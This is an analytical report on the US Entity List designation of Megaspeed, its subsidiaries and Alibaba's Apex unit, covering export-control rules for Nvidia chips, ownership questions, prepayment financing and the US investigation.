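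The US government has also restricted the H20 through a licence requirement. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that officials had told it to get a licence before sending H20s to China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. The requirement also covers other Nvidia chips that match the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed in exchanging data with other chips. It would matter for Apex if, as Liang reports, Apex belongs to Alibaba. It would matter for Megaspeed only if investigators established that its ultimate parent is Chinese.

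Officials told Nvidia that they were worried about H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. A separate foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(i), applies, like footnote 4, to any item with the necessary production link, but only if the supplier knows that the item is for a supercomputer in China or Macau. The EAR defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit or 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing power in a space of about 1,200 cubic metres. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) About 4,500 H20s would reach the 32-bit threshold.

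A supplier cannot avoid this rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes having reason to know. BIS has publicly named Megaspeed as a diversion risk, so a server maker with a large H20 order from the company would be unwise to accept a promise that the machines will stay in Malaysia. If the server maker has good evidence that they will stay there, the sale is probably lawful.

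The gap may also have little commercial effect. Bot Mutiny reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, so Megaspeed would have to find a server maker or reseller with its own stock. Many of them depend on Nvidia for supply and would not want to anger it. But the list is a company policy that Nvidia can change at any time, and it does not bind makers of other lower-performance chips.

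BIS could close the gap by adding footnote 4 to the seven entries. Including the footnote on 23 November would have been easier, because any one department on the End-User Review Committee can block a change to an existing entry.

### What the listing added to the five-country rule

The listing came four days after the November interim rule began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS chose the five countries because of what it calls an "unacceptable risk of diversion". It had announced in May 2025 that it planned extra licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand, according to 日本時事新聞. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

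The rules on selling Megaspeed an H100 server therefore changed twice in a week. Before 19 November, BIS did not enforce a licence requirement for such a sale to Singapore or Malaysia unless the buyer had a Chinese parent or another restriction applied. The November interim rule then required a licence, with case-by-case review, and the listing added a second licence requirement with a presumption of denial.

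McGuire's claim is more persuasive about this sequence of events than about what the regulation says. The country rule had already given BIS the power to stop the sale, and officials investigating Megaspeed could have refused every application under case-by-case review. McGuire argued that Commerce should rely on country-wide requirements instead of "playing whack-a-mole with Entity Listings". A company cannot escape a country-wide rule by setting up a new subsidiary under another name, but the rule also creates work for every legitimate buyer in the country and for the officials who review the applications.

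The two measures differ in more than the review policy:

| | Five-country rule | Listing of the seven companies |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Advanced chips, computers that contain them and related software and technology | Everything subject to the EAR |
| Where it applies | Five countries | Anywhere |
| Who it affects | All buyers except some with a US headquarters or parent | The seven companies |
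| Review policy | Case by case | Presumption of denial |

The listing also applies to Megaspeed International outside the five countries. If the company opened a data centre in Japan under its own name, the listing would apply to H100s sent there, even though the country rule would not.

The exemption for US companies also differs between the two measures. Under the November interim rule, the country requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there, as long as the supplier meets the BIS reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore receive advanced chips at its data centre in Johor, Malaysia, without a licence under the country requirement.

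That exemption does not extend to the Entity List. Suppose the American company hires MSFusion, one of the listed Malaysian companies, to receive the servers and forward them to its data centre. MSFusion is then an intermediate consignee and so a party to the transaction. The country rule still exempts the sale because the end user is American, but the supplier needs a licence because MSFusion is listed. The American company could avoid this requirement by hiring an unlisted firm instead.

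## Megaspeed's business and ownership

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese video game and cloud computing company. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Megaspeed's registered owner is now a Singapore company owned by a Singaporean businessman. Whether billions of dollars of past chip sales were legal may depend on who really controls Megaspeed.

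### From 7Road to Swiftdata

Megaspeed has existed as a legal company since 2015, when it was called 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), though many reports date it to 2023. In March 2023, five months after the first US controls on advanced chips, 7Road sold it to Huang Le Limited and it took its present name. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the buyer was a British Virgin Islands firm controlled by Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le. She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

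Her firm owned Megaspeed for eight months before selling it in November 2023 to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company that still holds all 10 million shares. Singapore's company register lists the shareholding, according to Liang (2026) in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*.

Four days after the sale, Nvidia named Megaspeed an official cloud partner, a status for companies that rent out computing on Nvidia's chips. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) says the approval came within four days of Megaspeed's "creation", but this is probably a mistaken reference to the sale, since the company was already eight years old, though new to the AI business. Nvidia may have started its checks before the sale.

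### How the business worked

Megaspeed is a "neocloud", a company that specialises in renting out GPUs for AI work. It bought the servers and placed them in other companies' data centres.

Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and server makers, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. An "Nvidia customer" may therefore rarely buy from Nvidia itself. Megaspeed's main supplier was Aivres Systems, a server maker in California. The corporate data company WireScreen identifies Aivres as a subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that has been on the Entity List since 2023. Nvidia would need a licence to supply Inspur, but legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company. Inspur and Aivres did not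 respond to the newspaper's questions. Nvidia has since said it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

Reuters obtained internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and describes them in *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026). The largest orders from Aivres were for Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary that imported most of the hardware. The last column is the order value divided by the number of units.

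| Hardware | Units | Order value | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 Blackwell modules | 249 | $804 million | $3.2 million |
| H100 servers | 2,362 | $578 million | $245,000 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | $547 million | $243,000 |
| H100 servers | 1,088 | $265 million | $244,000 |
| H200 servers | 818 | $199 million | $243,000 |

The GB300 "modules" cost $3.2 million each, so they are probably full racks of 72 GPUs each. If the other servers hold the usual eight GPUs, the five orders total about 70,000 GPUs. Reuters could not establish which orders were fulfilled. The GB300 order is the least likely to have been, because it dates from July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list.

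Megaspeed leased data centers for the servers, mostly in Malaysia. The largest agreement in the records, from May 2025, is with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts over seven years, at $897 million. YTL required a $300 million bank guarantee. Megaspeed also considered a $781 million deal for a 100-megawatt site, signed smaller leases, and planned to install 85 racks of servers in Bangkok.

One landlord, DayOne, told lenders in late November 2026 that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, to which it had leased 18 megawatts, according to anonymous sources in *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 18 megawatts could run roughly 1,800 such servers.

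A human resources manager at Megaspeed's Singapore office told The New York Times that most of the clients were Chinese. Nanos, Nishball and Patel name Alibaba as the main one in *MegaSpeed*, a short review for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They could not get access to any Megaspeed service to test it, which would make sense if the company leased whole clusters to a few large customers instead of selling computing by the hour to the public. The internal records also support this. One agreement with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, the same as the number of H200 servers in one of the Aivres orders, so Megaspeed may have bought those servers for that contract. But the records do not identify the final users of the computing, as Reuters notes in *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026).

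### Who paid for the servers

Megaspeed had very little money of its own and financed nearly all of its growth in 2024 with money it owed to others. At the end of 2023, it held $5.7 million in cash, according to Thairath Online, and its total assets were $32.9 million. A year later, its assets were almost $3 billion. Liang found that its liabilities had grown from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion over the same period, while its revenue for 2024 was only $294.3 million.

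Much of that money probably came from customers. A refundable deposit counts as a liability because the company may have to return it, and the internal records contain several very large ones. Two deposits from Apex in March 2025 come to about $3.45 million per Blackwell system, close to the price Megaspeed later agreed to pay Aivres for each GB300 module. Apex may therefore have paid most of the cost of the hardware before using it. A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that such prepayments are common between data centre firms and their customers. They make commercial sense because the customer secures scarce chips and the operator does not have to persuade a bank to finance a company with almost no history. They can also give a customer a great deal of influence over an operator in which it owns no shares.

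Megaspeed's auditors have accepted its financial statements without reservations in recent years. This is some evidence that the figures are sound, but such audits do not establish who ultimately controls a company or who uses its computers. Megaspeed has not published accounts for 2025.

### How much Nvidia hardware it imported

Bloomberg estimated in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023. It put the number of chips at about 136,000, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation. Imports on this scale would make Megaspeed Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Thairath Online reports that the estimate is based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data.

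Customs records of this sort list each shipment's importer, exporter, contents and declared value. One entry, from 27 June 2024, records $25.4 million of servers that Speedmatrix received by air from Aivres. They contained H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China before BIS restricted it in late 2023. Reporters can add up such entries for Megaspeed and its affiliates to get a minimum for its imports. That total would miss shipments to other countries and any that arrived under the name of an unknown affiliate. It also includes the price of the rest of each server, so it overstates what Nvidia earned. The total of $4.6 billion for 136,000 chips averages about $34,000 per chip, a plausible price for a GPU and its share of a server.

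The New York Times had reported a much lower figure of nearly $2 billion two months earlier. It used records from the trade data company ImportGenius to count more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. Bloomberg's figure covered a longer period, but this probably explains little of the gap, since the Times also found that shipments of advanced chips had stopped by late July 2025. More likely, Bloomberg's figure was higher because it included Indonesia or used more complete Malaysian data. Megaspeed's accounts fit the higher estimate better, because they show almost $3 billion in assets at the end of 2024, when the Times's count was still below $2 billion. However, some of those assets may have been cash or advance payments to suppliers.

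C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade networks, also gives $4.6 billion, but it takes the number from press reports and so does not independently confirm it. The internal records that Reuters reviewed total $13.3 billion, but that includes leases, loans, deposits and amendments to earlier contracts, some of which overlap, so it does not measure the value of the chips that Megaspeed received.

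Nvidia told the newspaper in October 2025 that Megaspeed ran "a small commercial cloud". The description is defensible by Nvidia's standards, because its worldwide data centre sales were about $115 billion the previous year. Morgan Stanley had projected that Megaspeed would buy up to $3.2 billion of Nvidia's most powerful computers in a year, but Megaspeed's purchases had stalled by then.

### Why ownership matters in law

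The licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent took effect in November 2023, so a supplier selling H100 servers to Speedmatrix in 2024 had to check who ultimately owned it. Records showed that Speedmatrix belonged to Megaspeed, which belonged to Swiftdata, which belonged to a Singaporean. If those records were accurate and Speedmatrix was not headquartered in China, the supplier needed no licence on this ground.

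If 7Road had still been the owner, every such sale would have needed a licence, and BIS would almost certainly have refused it.

The timing of the two sales is suspicious but proves little. 7Road sold the company seven months before BIS published the test based on a buyer's parent company, so it cannot have been reacting to the text of that rule. The second sale, to Swiftdata, happened in the month the rule took effect. It may have been an attempt to put a Singaporean owner in place, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

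### Who is behind Swiftdata

Swiftdata's owner, Tan Yong Pong, also known as James Tan, is the sole director of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed. Thairath Online describes him as Megaspeed's chief executive. The Straits Times reported in October 2025 that he was 54 and had started his first two businesses in 1996, followed by several others, most of which no longer exist. A relative at his Singapore address said he did not live there and was believed to be in China. Megaspeed's human resources manager told The New York Times that he was never at the office.

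Reporters have not found Swiftdata at work either. In 2025 its address led to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach Tan. In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registration to a unit that an interior design firm says it has occupied for more than four years. The design firm's co-founder told Liang he had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. The address may have an innocent explanation, because the same person is company secretary to Swiftdata, Megaspeed and the design firm, and holding companies often have no office of their own.

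Nvidia's compliance team investigated Megaspeed and concluded that its owner was "based and headquartered outside China, with no China shareholders". This matches the register, but the register does not rule out a private agreement under which Tan holds the shares for someone else. No published evidence establishes that one exists. If investigators found such an agreement with a Chinese company, suppliers would have to consider whether that company had been the ultimate parent all along. The location of the headquarters is a separate issue. The human resources manager said that most of the firm's directors were in China and seldom visited Singapore, which would matter if officials argued that Megaspeed was really run from China.

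Outside researchers have linked Megaspeed to China but have not shown that it is Chinese-owned. C4ADS says only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to the country. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) traces a network of companies connecting Megaspeed to "historical" Chinese state investment. One such link is the state shareholders of 7Road, Megaspeed's former parent, but having a former parent with such ties does not trigger the licence requirement.

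### Alice Huang's role

Alice Huang seems to have run Megaspeed for some time after she disappeared from its public filings. Singapore's register lists her as director and managing director only from March to November 2023, and her firm sold its shares in the company that November. But US officials interviewed her as chief executive when they visited in June 2025. In November 2026, Singapore's home affairs ministry said that police had investigated her as Megaspeed's "then chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers", according to the summary in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026).

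Singapore police found too little evidence that she had committed an offence, but said she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role.

CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls her the "controlling shareholder", in the present tense. Public records do not support this, because Swiftdata holds every share in Megaspeed and Tan is Swiftdata's reported owner. The ministry's phrase "key controllers" refers to an earlier period, and a person can control a company without holding its shares.

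Before Megaspeed, she was executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in the games company 7Road. *Alice Huang's Rise* (Zhou, 2026) identifies her former employer as Hexi Investment, a private equity firm that Kang Wei founded. The Chinese business publication Caixin treats her and Kang as partners in the headline of *康伟与黄乐的算力帝国崩塌 鸠占鹊巢后前景几何* (2026), which refers to the collapse of Kang Wei and Huang Le's "computing empire". Kang does not appear in the Singapore records that Liang describes.

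In a statement on 15 November 2026, Megaspeed said that Alice Huang formally left on 30 August 2025 and had held no role since. This does not conflict with the ministry's account, which covers the months before she left. The company also said that its business was lawful, that no verifiable evidence supported the allegations against it, and that it had hired outside lawyers to examine media reports about its operations. It declined to comment on Alice Huang's private life.

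## The six companies listed with Megaspeed

Five of the six companies that BIS listed alongside Megaspeed belong to Megaspeed's corporate group. The sixth, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex rented computing power from Megaspeed and appears to have paid billions of dollars for it in advance.

| Company | Listed under | Owner | Known activity | Link to Megaspeed |
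|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba | Rents computing capacity and pays for it in advance | Customer and secured creditor |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Tan Yong Pong, according to public records | Holds Megaspeed's shares | Parent |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed | Imports servers and runs them in leased data centres | Subsidiary |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Megaspeed | Unknown | Subsidiary |
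| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia, but probably Indonesian | Megaspeed | Very little known | Subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Megaspeed | Ordered parts for a Bangkok data centre | Subsidiary |

### The companies in Megaspeed's group

Speedmatrix does most of the group's physical business. AsiaOne reported that it had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2 billion) at the end of 2024. That was roughly two thirds of the group's total. Malaysia's trade ministry describes it as a data centre tenant that brings in its own servers and AI chips, according to the Taiwanese news portal 蕃新聞 (Yam News) in *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, Malaysia (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

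The ministry has also said that it never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, so the lack of clearance is less damaging to the companies than it may seem. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send high-performance US chips out of the country.

Little is known about MSFusion. BIS listed four addresses for it, in Johor Bahru, Kuala Lumpur, Iskandar Puteri and Kota Tinggi. One is a unit in a Johor commercial complex. 日本時事新聞 compared the entries and found that this unit is next door to one that Speedmatrix uses. Reuters' accounts of Megaspeed's internal records describe deals by the Singapore, Malaysian, Thai and Indonesian businesses but do not mention MSFusion by name.

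According to The Straits Times, the Thai company agreed to buy $22 million of parts for 85 racks of servers with Nvidia's GB200 chips, and Megaspeed planned to install the racks in Bangkok in April 2025. The parts did not include Nvidia hardware. At the price Speedmatrix later agreed to pay for similar racks, the servers would have cost about $270 million. It is unclear who was going to buy them or whether they arrived.

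Swiftdata's listing probably has the smallest direct effect, since reporters have found no sign that the company buys goods. But the listing stops the group from ordering in its parent's name to get around the restrictions.

### Why an Indonesian company is listed under Malaysia

"PT" stands for *Perseroan Terbatas*, the Indonesian term for a limited company. A private company in Malaysia would normally have "Sdn. Bhd." after its name, as Speedmatrix and MSFusion do. Within a day, the Malaysian trade ministry said that only those two companies were Malaysian, according to The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026). 蕃新聞, relaying a Thai newspaper's report, adds that the ministry had no record of PT Megaspeed operating in a Malaysian data centre or renting space in one.

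PT Megaspeed is most likely the group's Indonesian subsidiary. Cheong and Liang (2026) report in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five foreign countries at the end of 2024. AsiaOne lists three in Malaysia and one each in Indonesia, Thailand, Australia and the United States. The internal records also include loans involving an Indonesian subsidiary.

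BIS has not explained the classification. All three addresses it published for PT Megaspeed are in Malaysia and also appear in Speedmatrix's entry. Officials may have found PT Megaspeed's name on invoices or shipping documents with Speedmatrix's addresses, and classified the company by address instead of by where it was incorporated. They may also have made a mistake.

The country heading probably makes little legal difference, because the licence requirement applies to the company. A supplier with an order from PT Megaspeed in Jakarta should therefore treat the buyer as listed. The main danger is that a supplier will search only the Indonesian entries and miss the company.

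If PT Megaspeed is Indonesian, the breakdown also implies a third Malaysian subsidiary that BIS did not list. BIS did not list the Australian or US subsidiaries either. While the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, the listing does not stop a supplier from sending ordinary US goods to the Australian company for its own use.

### Apex's contracts with Megaspeed

Apex dates from July 2023 and has its registered address at Lazada One, a Singapore building that Alibaba leases with its online shopping company Lazada. Its immediate parent is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding, according to Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Alibaba Group Holding is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou, China. The US rule on advanced chips is based on where a company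 has its headquarters, so suppliers have needed a licence to sell such chips to Apex since November 2023, but they did not need one to sell to a company that rented computing to Apex.

In January 2024 Apex signed a services agreement with Megaspeed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg the agreement let Megaspeed rent AI computing to Alibaba. On 18 June 2024 Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, about 14 times Megaspeed's total assets at the end of 2023. Customs records cited by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment.

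The person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit. Stanciuc notes that such deposits are standard for neoclouds, which wait for a guaranteed customer before buying chips. The timing supports that account, though Megaspeed must have arranged its first orders before the money arrived, since suppliers rarely fill a large server order in a few days.

The arrangement then grew quickly. The Straits Times lists these entries for Apex in Megaspeed's internal records:

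| Entry | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly service agreements, late 2024 | $14 million to $16 million each | Computing services |
| Refundable deposit, March 2025 | $2.12 billion | 615 computing modules |
| Refundable deposit, March 2025 | $1.52 billion | 440 systems with Blackwell chips |
| Supplementary agreement | $1.1 billion | 44,820 petaflops of computing, due by 28 February 2026 |
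| Agreement | $445 million | 2,248 computing modules |
| Indonesian project | About $340 million | 625 systems |
| Additional deposits | $110 million | Not stated |
| Deposit refund | $50 million | Not stated |

The two large deposits come under amendments to an existing agreement that runs until March 2028. The monthly agreements give a rough idea of how many GPUs Apex rented before the Blackwell chips arrived. At $2 per GPU per hour, a plausible bulk price for an H100 at the time, $15 million would have rented about 10,000 GPUs for a month.

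Reuters separately reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to "Megaspeed and other companies" for computing in Southeast Asia. This total probably includes the $474 million paid in 2024, because that payment, the two deposits of March 2025 and the $110 million in additional deposits add up to $4.2 billion. The match could be a coincidence, particularly as Reuters did not name the other companies.

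### How prepayment provides computing without a chip purchase

The example below shows the arrangement for a single rack of Blackwell chips. Its prices are averages from Apex's deposits of March 2025 and Speedmatrix's order of July 2025, so they may not match those of any actual rack.

1. Apex agrees to rent the rack's computing power for several years and pays Megaspeed a refundable deposit of about $3.45 million.
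2. Speedmatrix orders the rack from the server maker Aivres for about $3.2 million, plus about $550,000 of additional components. The deposit covers roughly nine tenths of the cost.
3. Aivres ships the rack to Malaysia. According to company registers, the buyer is a Malaysian company with a Singaporean owner, so if the registers are accurate, Aivres did not need a licence for this sale before November 2026.
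4. Speedmatrix installs the rack in leased data centre space. It also pledges equipment to Apex, which can claim it if Speedmatrix breaks the contract.
5. Alibaba's engineers send programs and data to the rack over the internet and get the results back. Apex pays for the service, and in a typical contract the operator eventually returns the deposit or deducts it from the bills.

Alibaba gets to use a machine that its subsidiary could not have bought without a licence. Apex neither imports nor owns the rack, and until November 2026 BIS did not treat renting computing as an export. The deposit gives Megaspeed, which has almost no money, the funds it needs, and the pledge gives Apex some protection if Megaspeed fails to deliver.

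Apex's payments should not be added to Megaspeed's hardware purchases, because this could count the same money twice. In this example, adding the deposit to the purchase would give a total of more than $7 million for about $3.75 million of hardware, because the money would be counted once when Apex paid Megaspeed and again when Speedmatrix paid Aivres.

The internal records probably contain several real cases of this. The clearest is the $1.1 billion agreement for 44,820 petaflops. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips can perform 180 petaflops of 16-bit operations, so 249 racks provide exactly 44,820. Speedmatrix's July 2025 order was for the same number of GB300 modules. Apex was almost certainly reserving computing capacity on those machines, although Megaspeed may never have received them. Some entries involved no outside customer or supplier. For example, Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian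 companies had about $300 million of cloud service agreements with each other.

### What Apex could claim if Megaspeed failed

News organisations differ on what the collateral was. Cheong and Liang found that Speedmatrix pledged specified IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights under an agreement dated 18 June 2024, the day of the prepayment. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix. According to AsiaOne, the Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business.

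These accounts may all be right. Speedmatrix can pledge its equipment, but only Megaspeed can pledge Speedmatrix's shares, because it owns them. Lenders often take both kinds of security. Each company files in its own country, so reporters could find different pledges in the Singapore and Malaysian registers. The pledge over the equipment was still active on 11 November 2026.

US export rules limit what Apex can do with this security. Seizing the servers for its own use would be an in-country transfer to a new user. Because Apex has a Chinese parent, it would have needed a licence to take over advanced chips even in 2024. Since 23 November 2026 it has needed one for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will almost certainly refuse. If Apex took the shares instead, the servers could stay where they were, but Speedmatrix would have a Chinese ultimate parent. Apex's most realistic option is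 probably to sell the equipment and keep the proceeds, though the buyer may need a licence too.

### Whether Apex was really the buyer

In May 2026 the short-seller Culper Research alleged that much of the money Megaspeed spent on Nvidia hardware may have come from Alibaba through Apex, according to Cheong and Liang. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell. Records that journalists have since found support much of Culper's account of the money. They do not establish that the financing was illegal, and AsiaOne notes that they do not show any hardware reaching China.

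Investigators might still argue that Apex was effectively the buyer. It paid in advance for most of the hardware, took a security interest in it and reserved computing capacity that matches whole orders from Aivres. This matters because, according to AsiaOne, US rules from 2023 were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips that other companies acquired for Chinese ones.

The counterargument is that Speedmatrix owned and ran the servers, and Apex was paying for a service. Prepayment is normal in this business, and a customer that prepays a young company billions of dollars has strong reason to ask for security.

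The answer probably depends on unpublished contract terms, including whether Megaspeed could rent the servers to other customers when Apex did not need them, and who would keep them in 2028. If Apex could take them over for a token price at the end of the contract, the arrangement would look much more like buying in instalments. It would look like an ordinary lease of computing if Megaspeed kept the servers and could rent them out again.

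### Alibaba's response

The only ground BIS gave for listing Apex was the "significant risk" of diversion that it also cited for the other six companies. It has not publicly accused Apex of being a disguised buyer. Bloomberg reported that the specific findings behind the decision were unclear, and that this may be the first time the United States has put an Alibaba subsidiary on the Entity List. Officials may have been worried about the collateral, which gave a Chinese-owned company a claim on a large stock of restricted hardware. They may also have listed Apex simply because it was Megaspeed's most important customer.

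Liang reports that an Alibaba spokesperson called the listing "erroneous" the next day and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Alibaba did not deny that Apex had rented computing from Megaspeed or paid for it in advance.

The denial does not very directly address the risk of diversion that BIS cited, which could exist even if Alibaba's statement is completely true. Alibaba would have a stronger case for removal if it could show that the risk was gone, for example because Apex had ended its contracts with Megaspeed and given up its claim on the servers.

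Alibaba also said that it would "seek all legal avenues". A week later, AsiaOne reported that the company disputed the listing, but the article did not mention a lawsuit or a request for removal. Alibaba may have asked for removal privately.

### What Alibaba could lose

Alibaba needs chips to train its Qwen family of AI models and to serve its cloud computing customers. It has not disclosed how much of its computing came from Megaspeed. The two deposits of March 2025 cover 1,055 systems, or about 76,000 Blackwell GPUs if each system is a full rack of 72. Bloomberg's import estimate implies that Megaspeed received at least 68,000 Blackwell chips in all. Alibaba may therefore have reserved nearly all of Megaspeed's most powerful hardware, but it is unclear how much of it Megaspeed delivered.

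The listing does not require anyone to switch these machines off, but Alibaba could lose access to them if more of Megaspeed's landlords follow DayOne in ending their contracts. Malaysia plans to advise data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies, according to The Star's *Malaysia tells data centres to cut off firms on US blacklist* (2026). That would also make it hard for Apex to lease its own space in Malaysia.

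Training would probably suffer more than everyday use of finished models. A large training run needs thousands of fast chips working together in one place, while a company can spread user requests across many smaller sites and weaker chips. Alibaba cannot easily replace the Blackwell chips in China, since Nvidia has stopped shipping even the older H200 there. It could look for another neocloud in Southeast Asia, but the November interim rule restricts the supply of chips for large rentals by Chinese companies.

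Alibaba is relying on increasingly capable chips of its own design to limit the long-term damage from US restrictions on remote access, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* (2026). The week before the listing, Alibaba forecast that growth in its AI revenue would slow in 2027 and recover by 2028. It did not yet know that Apex would be on the Entity List, so the slowdown could be worse than it expected.

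Apex's deposits are also at risk. The Entity List does not bar Megaspeed from repaying them, but Megaspeed seems to have spent much of the money on servers and would have to raise the cash while landlords and suppliers are leaving. If it cannot, Apex will have to rely on collateral that US export rules prevent it from taking for its own use without a licence.

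## The investigation and the evidence that chips reached China

Megaspeed could afford so much hardware because of Apex's deposits. US investigators have been looking into whether all of that hardware stayed in Southeast Asia since 2024. By early December 2026, they had not publicly identified any shipment from Megaspeed to China, and no prosecutor had announced charges against the company.

### The US inquiry since 2024

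The fullest official account is a joint statement with the Commerce Department that the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November 2026. The two departments gave this sequence:

- **2024:** Commerce opened an investigation into "potential export control violations" after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
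- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. BIS agents and Singapore law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang as its chief executive.
- **Later, on a date they did not give:** The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments did not describe the suspicious activity. It may have been only that an almost unknown company was importing servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

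Investigators had to ask about indirect sales because Megaspeed bought most of its servers from Aivres. They could learn from Nvidia's records which chips went to Aivres, but they would probably need Aivres's records to learn which of those chips ended up in Megaspeed's servers.

The departments also did not publish the result of the June visit. It was presumably in Singapore, since Singapore officers took part, while most of Megaspeed's servers were in Malaysia. Agents in Singapore could read contracts and question the chief executive, but could not count servers in Johor. Unless there were other visits that the departments did not mention, they probably learned more about who ran Megaspeed than about where its chips were.

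### The reported pause at Commerce

A week before the joint statement, The New York Times reported that Commerce's work on Megaspeed had stopped suddenly in late 2025. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had emailed the agents to ask about the inquiry. Company lawyers often talk to agents about cases that involve their firms, but Teter alarmed these agents by saying that Jeff Kessler, the presidential appointee who heads BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them.

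Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, dates the email to August 2025. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the correspondence to Kessler, and a Commerce official told the Times that he instructed them to keep handling the case strictly by the book. Some officials still thought that the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the case quickly moved to the Justice Department to protect it from that risk. The Justice Department also asked Commerce to pause its own work. ("Quickly" is hard to square with an email in August and a halt late in the year.)

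Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the Times that the company talks to officials to answer their questions, share what it knows and ask for guidance. Kessler did not respond to the newspaper. A Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026).

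*U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (YAC News, 2026) reports that after Teter called Kessler, investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. YAC News is a little-known outlet, and its claim needs confirmation. Commerce has not said who gave the order. If the report is right, the order may have mattered more than the email, because the agents needed Nvidia's records and could no longer ask for them without a political appointee's approval.

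In their joint statement, the departments confirmed that a criminal investigation was under way, so the case did not end when Commerce stopped. They wrote that they wanted to correct "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting", but they did not identify the reports or mention Teter's email, Kessler or a pause.

The most important omission is the date of the Justice Department's takeover. The departments said only that it came after the June 2025 visit. An email sent in August could not have caused a takeover in July, but the Times's account remains plausible if the takeover happened in November or December.

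A transfer of this kind is not suspicious in itself. BIS agents can investigate crimes, but only prosecutors can bring charges, and prosecutors often ask an agency to delay its own penalties and interviews while they build a case. It would be more unusual for the agents who knew the case best to stop working on it. The departments wrote that they were now "working together", but the agents could still have stopped work for a time before that.

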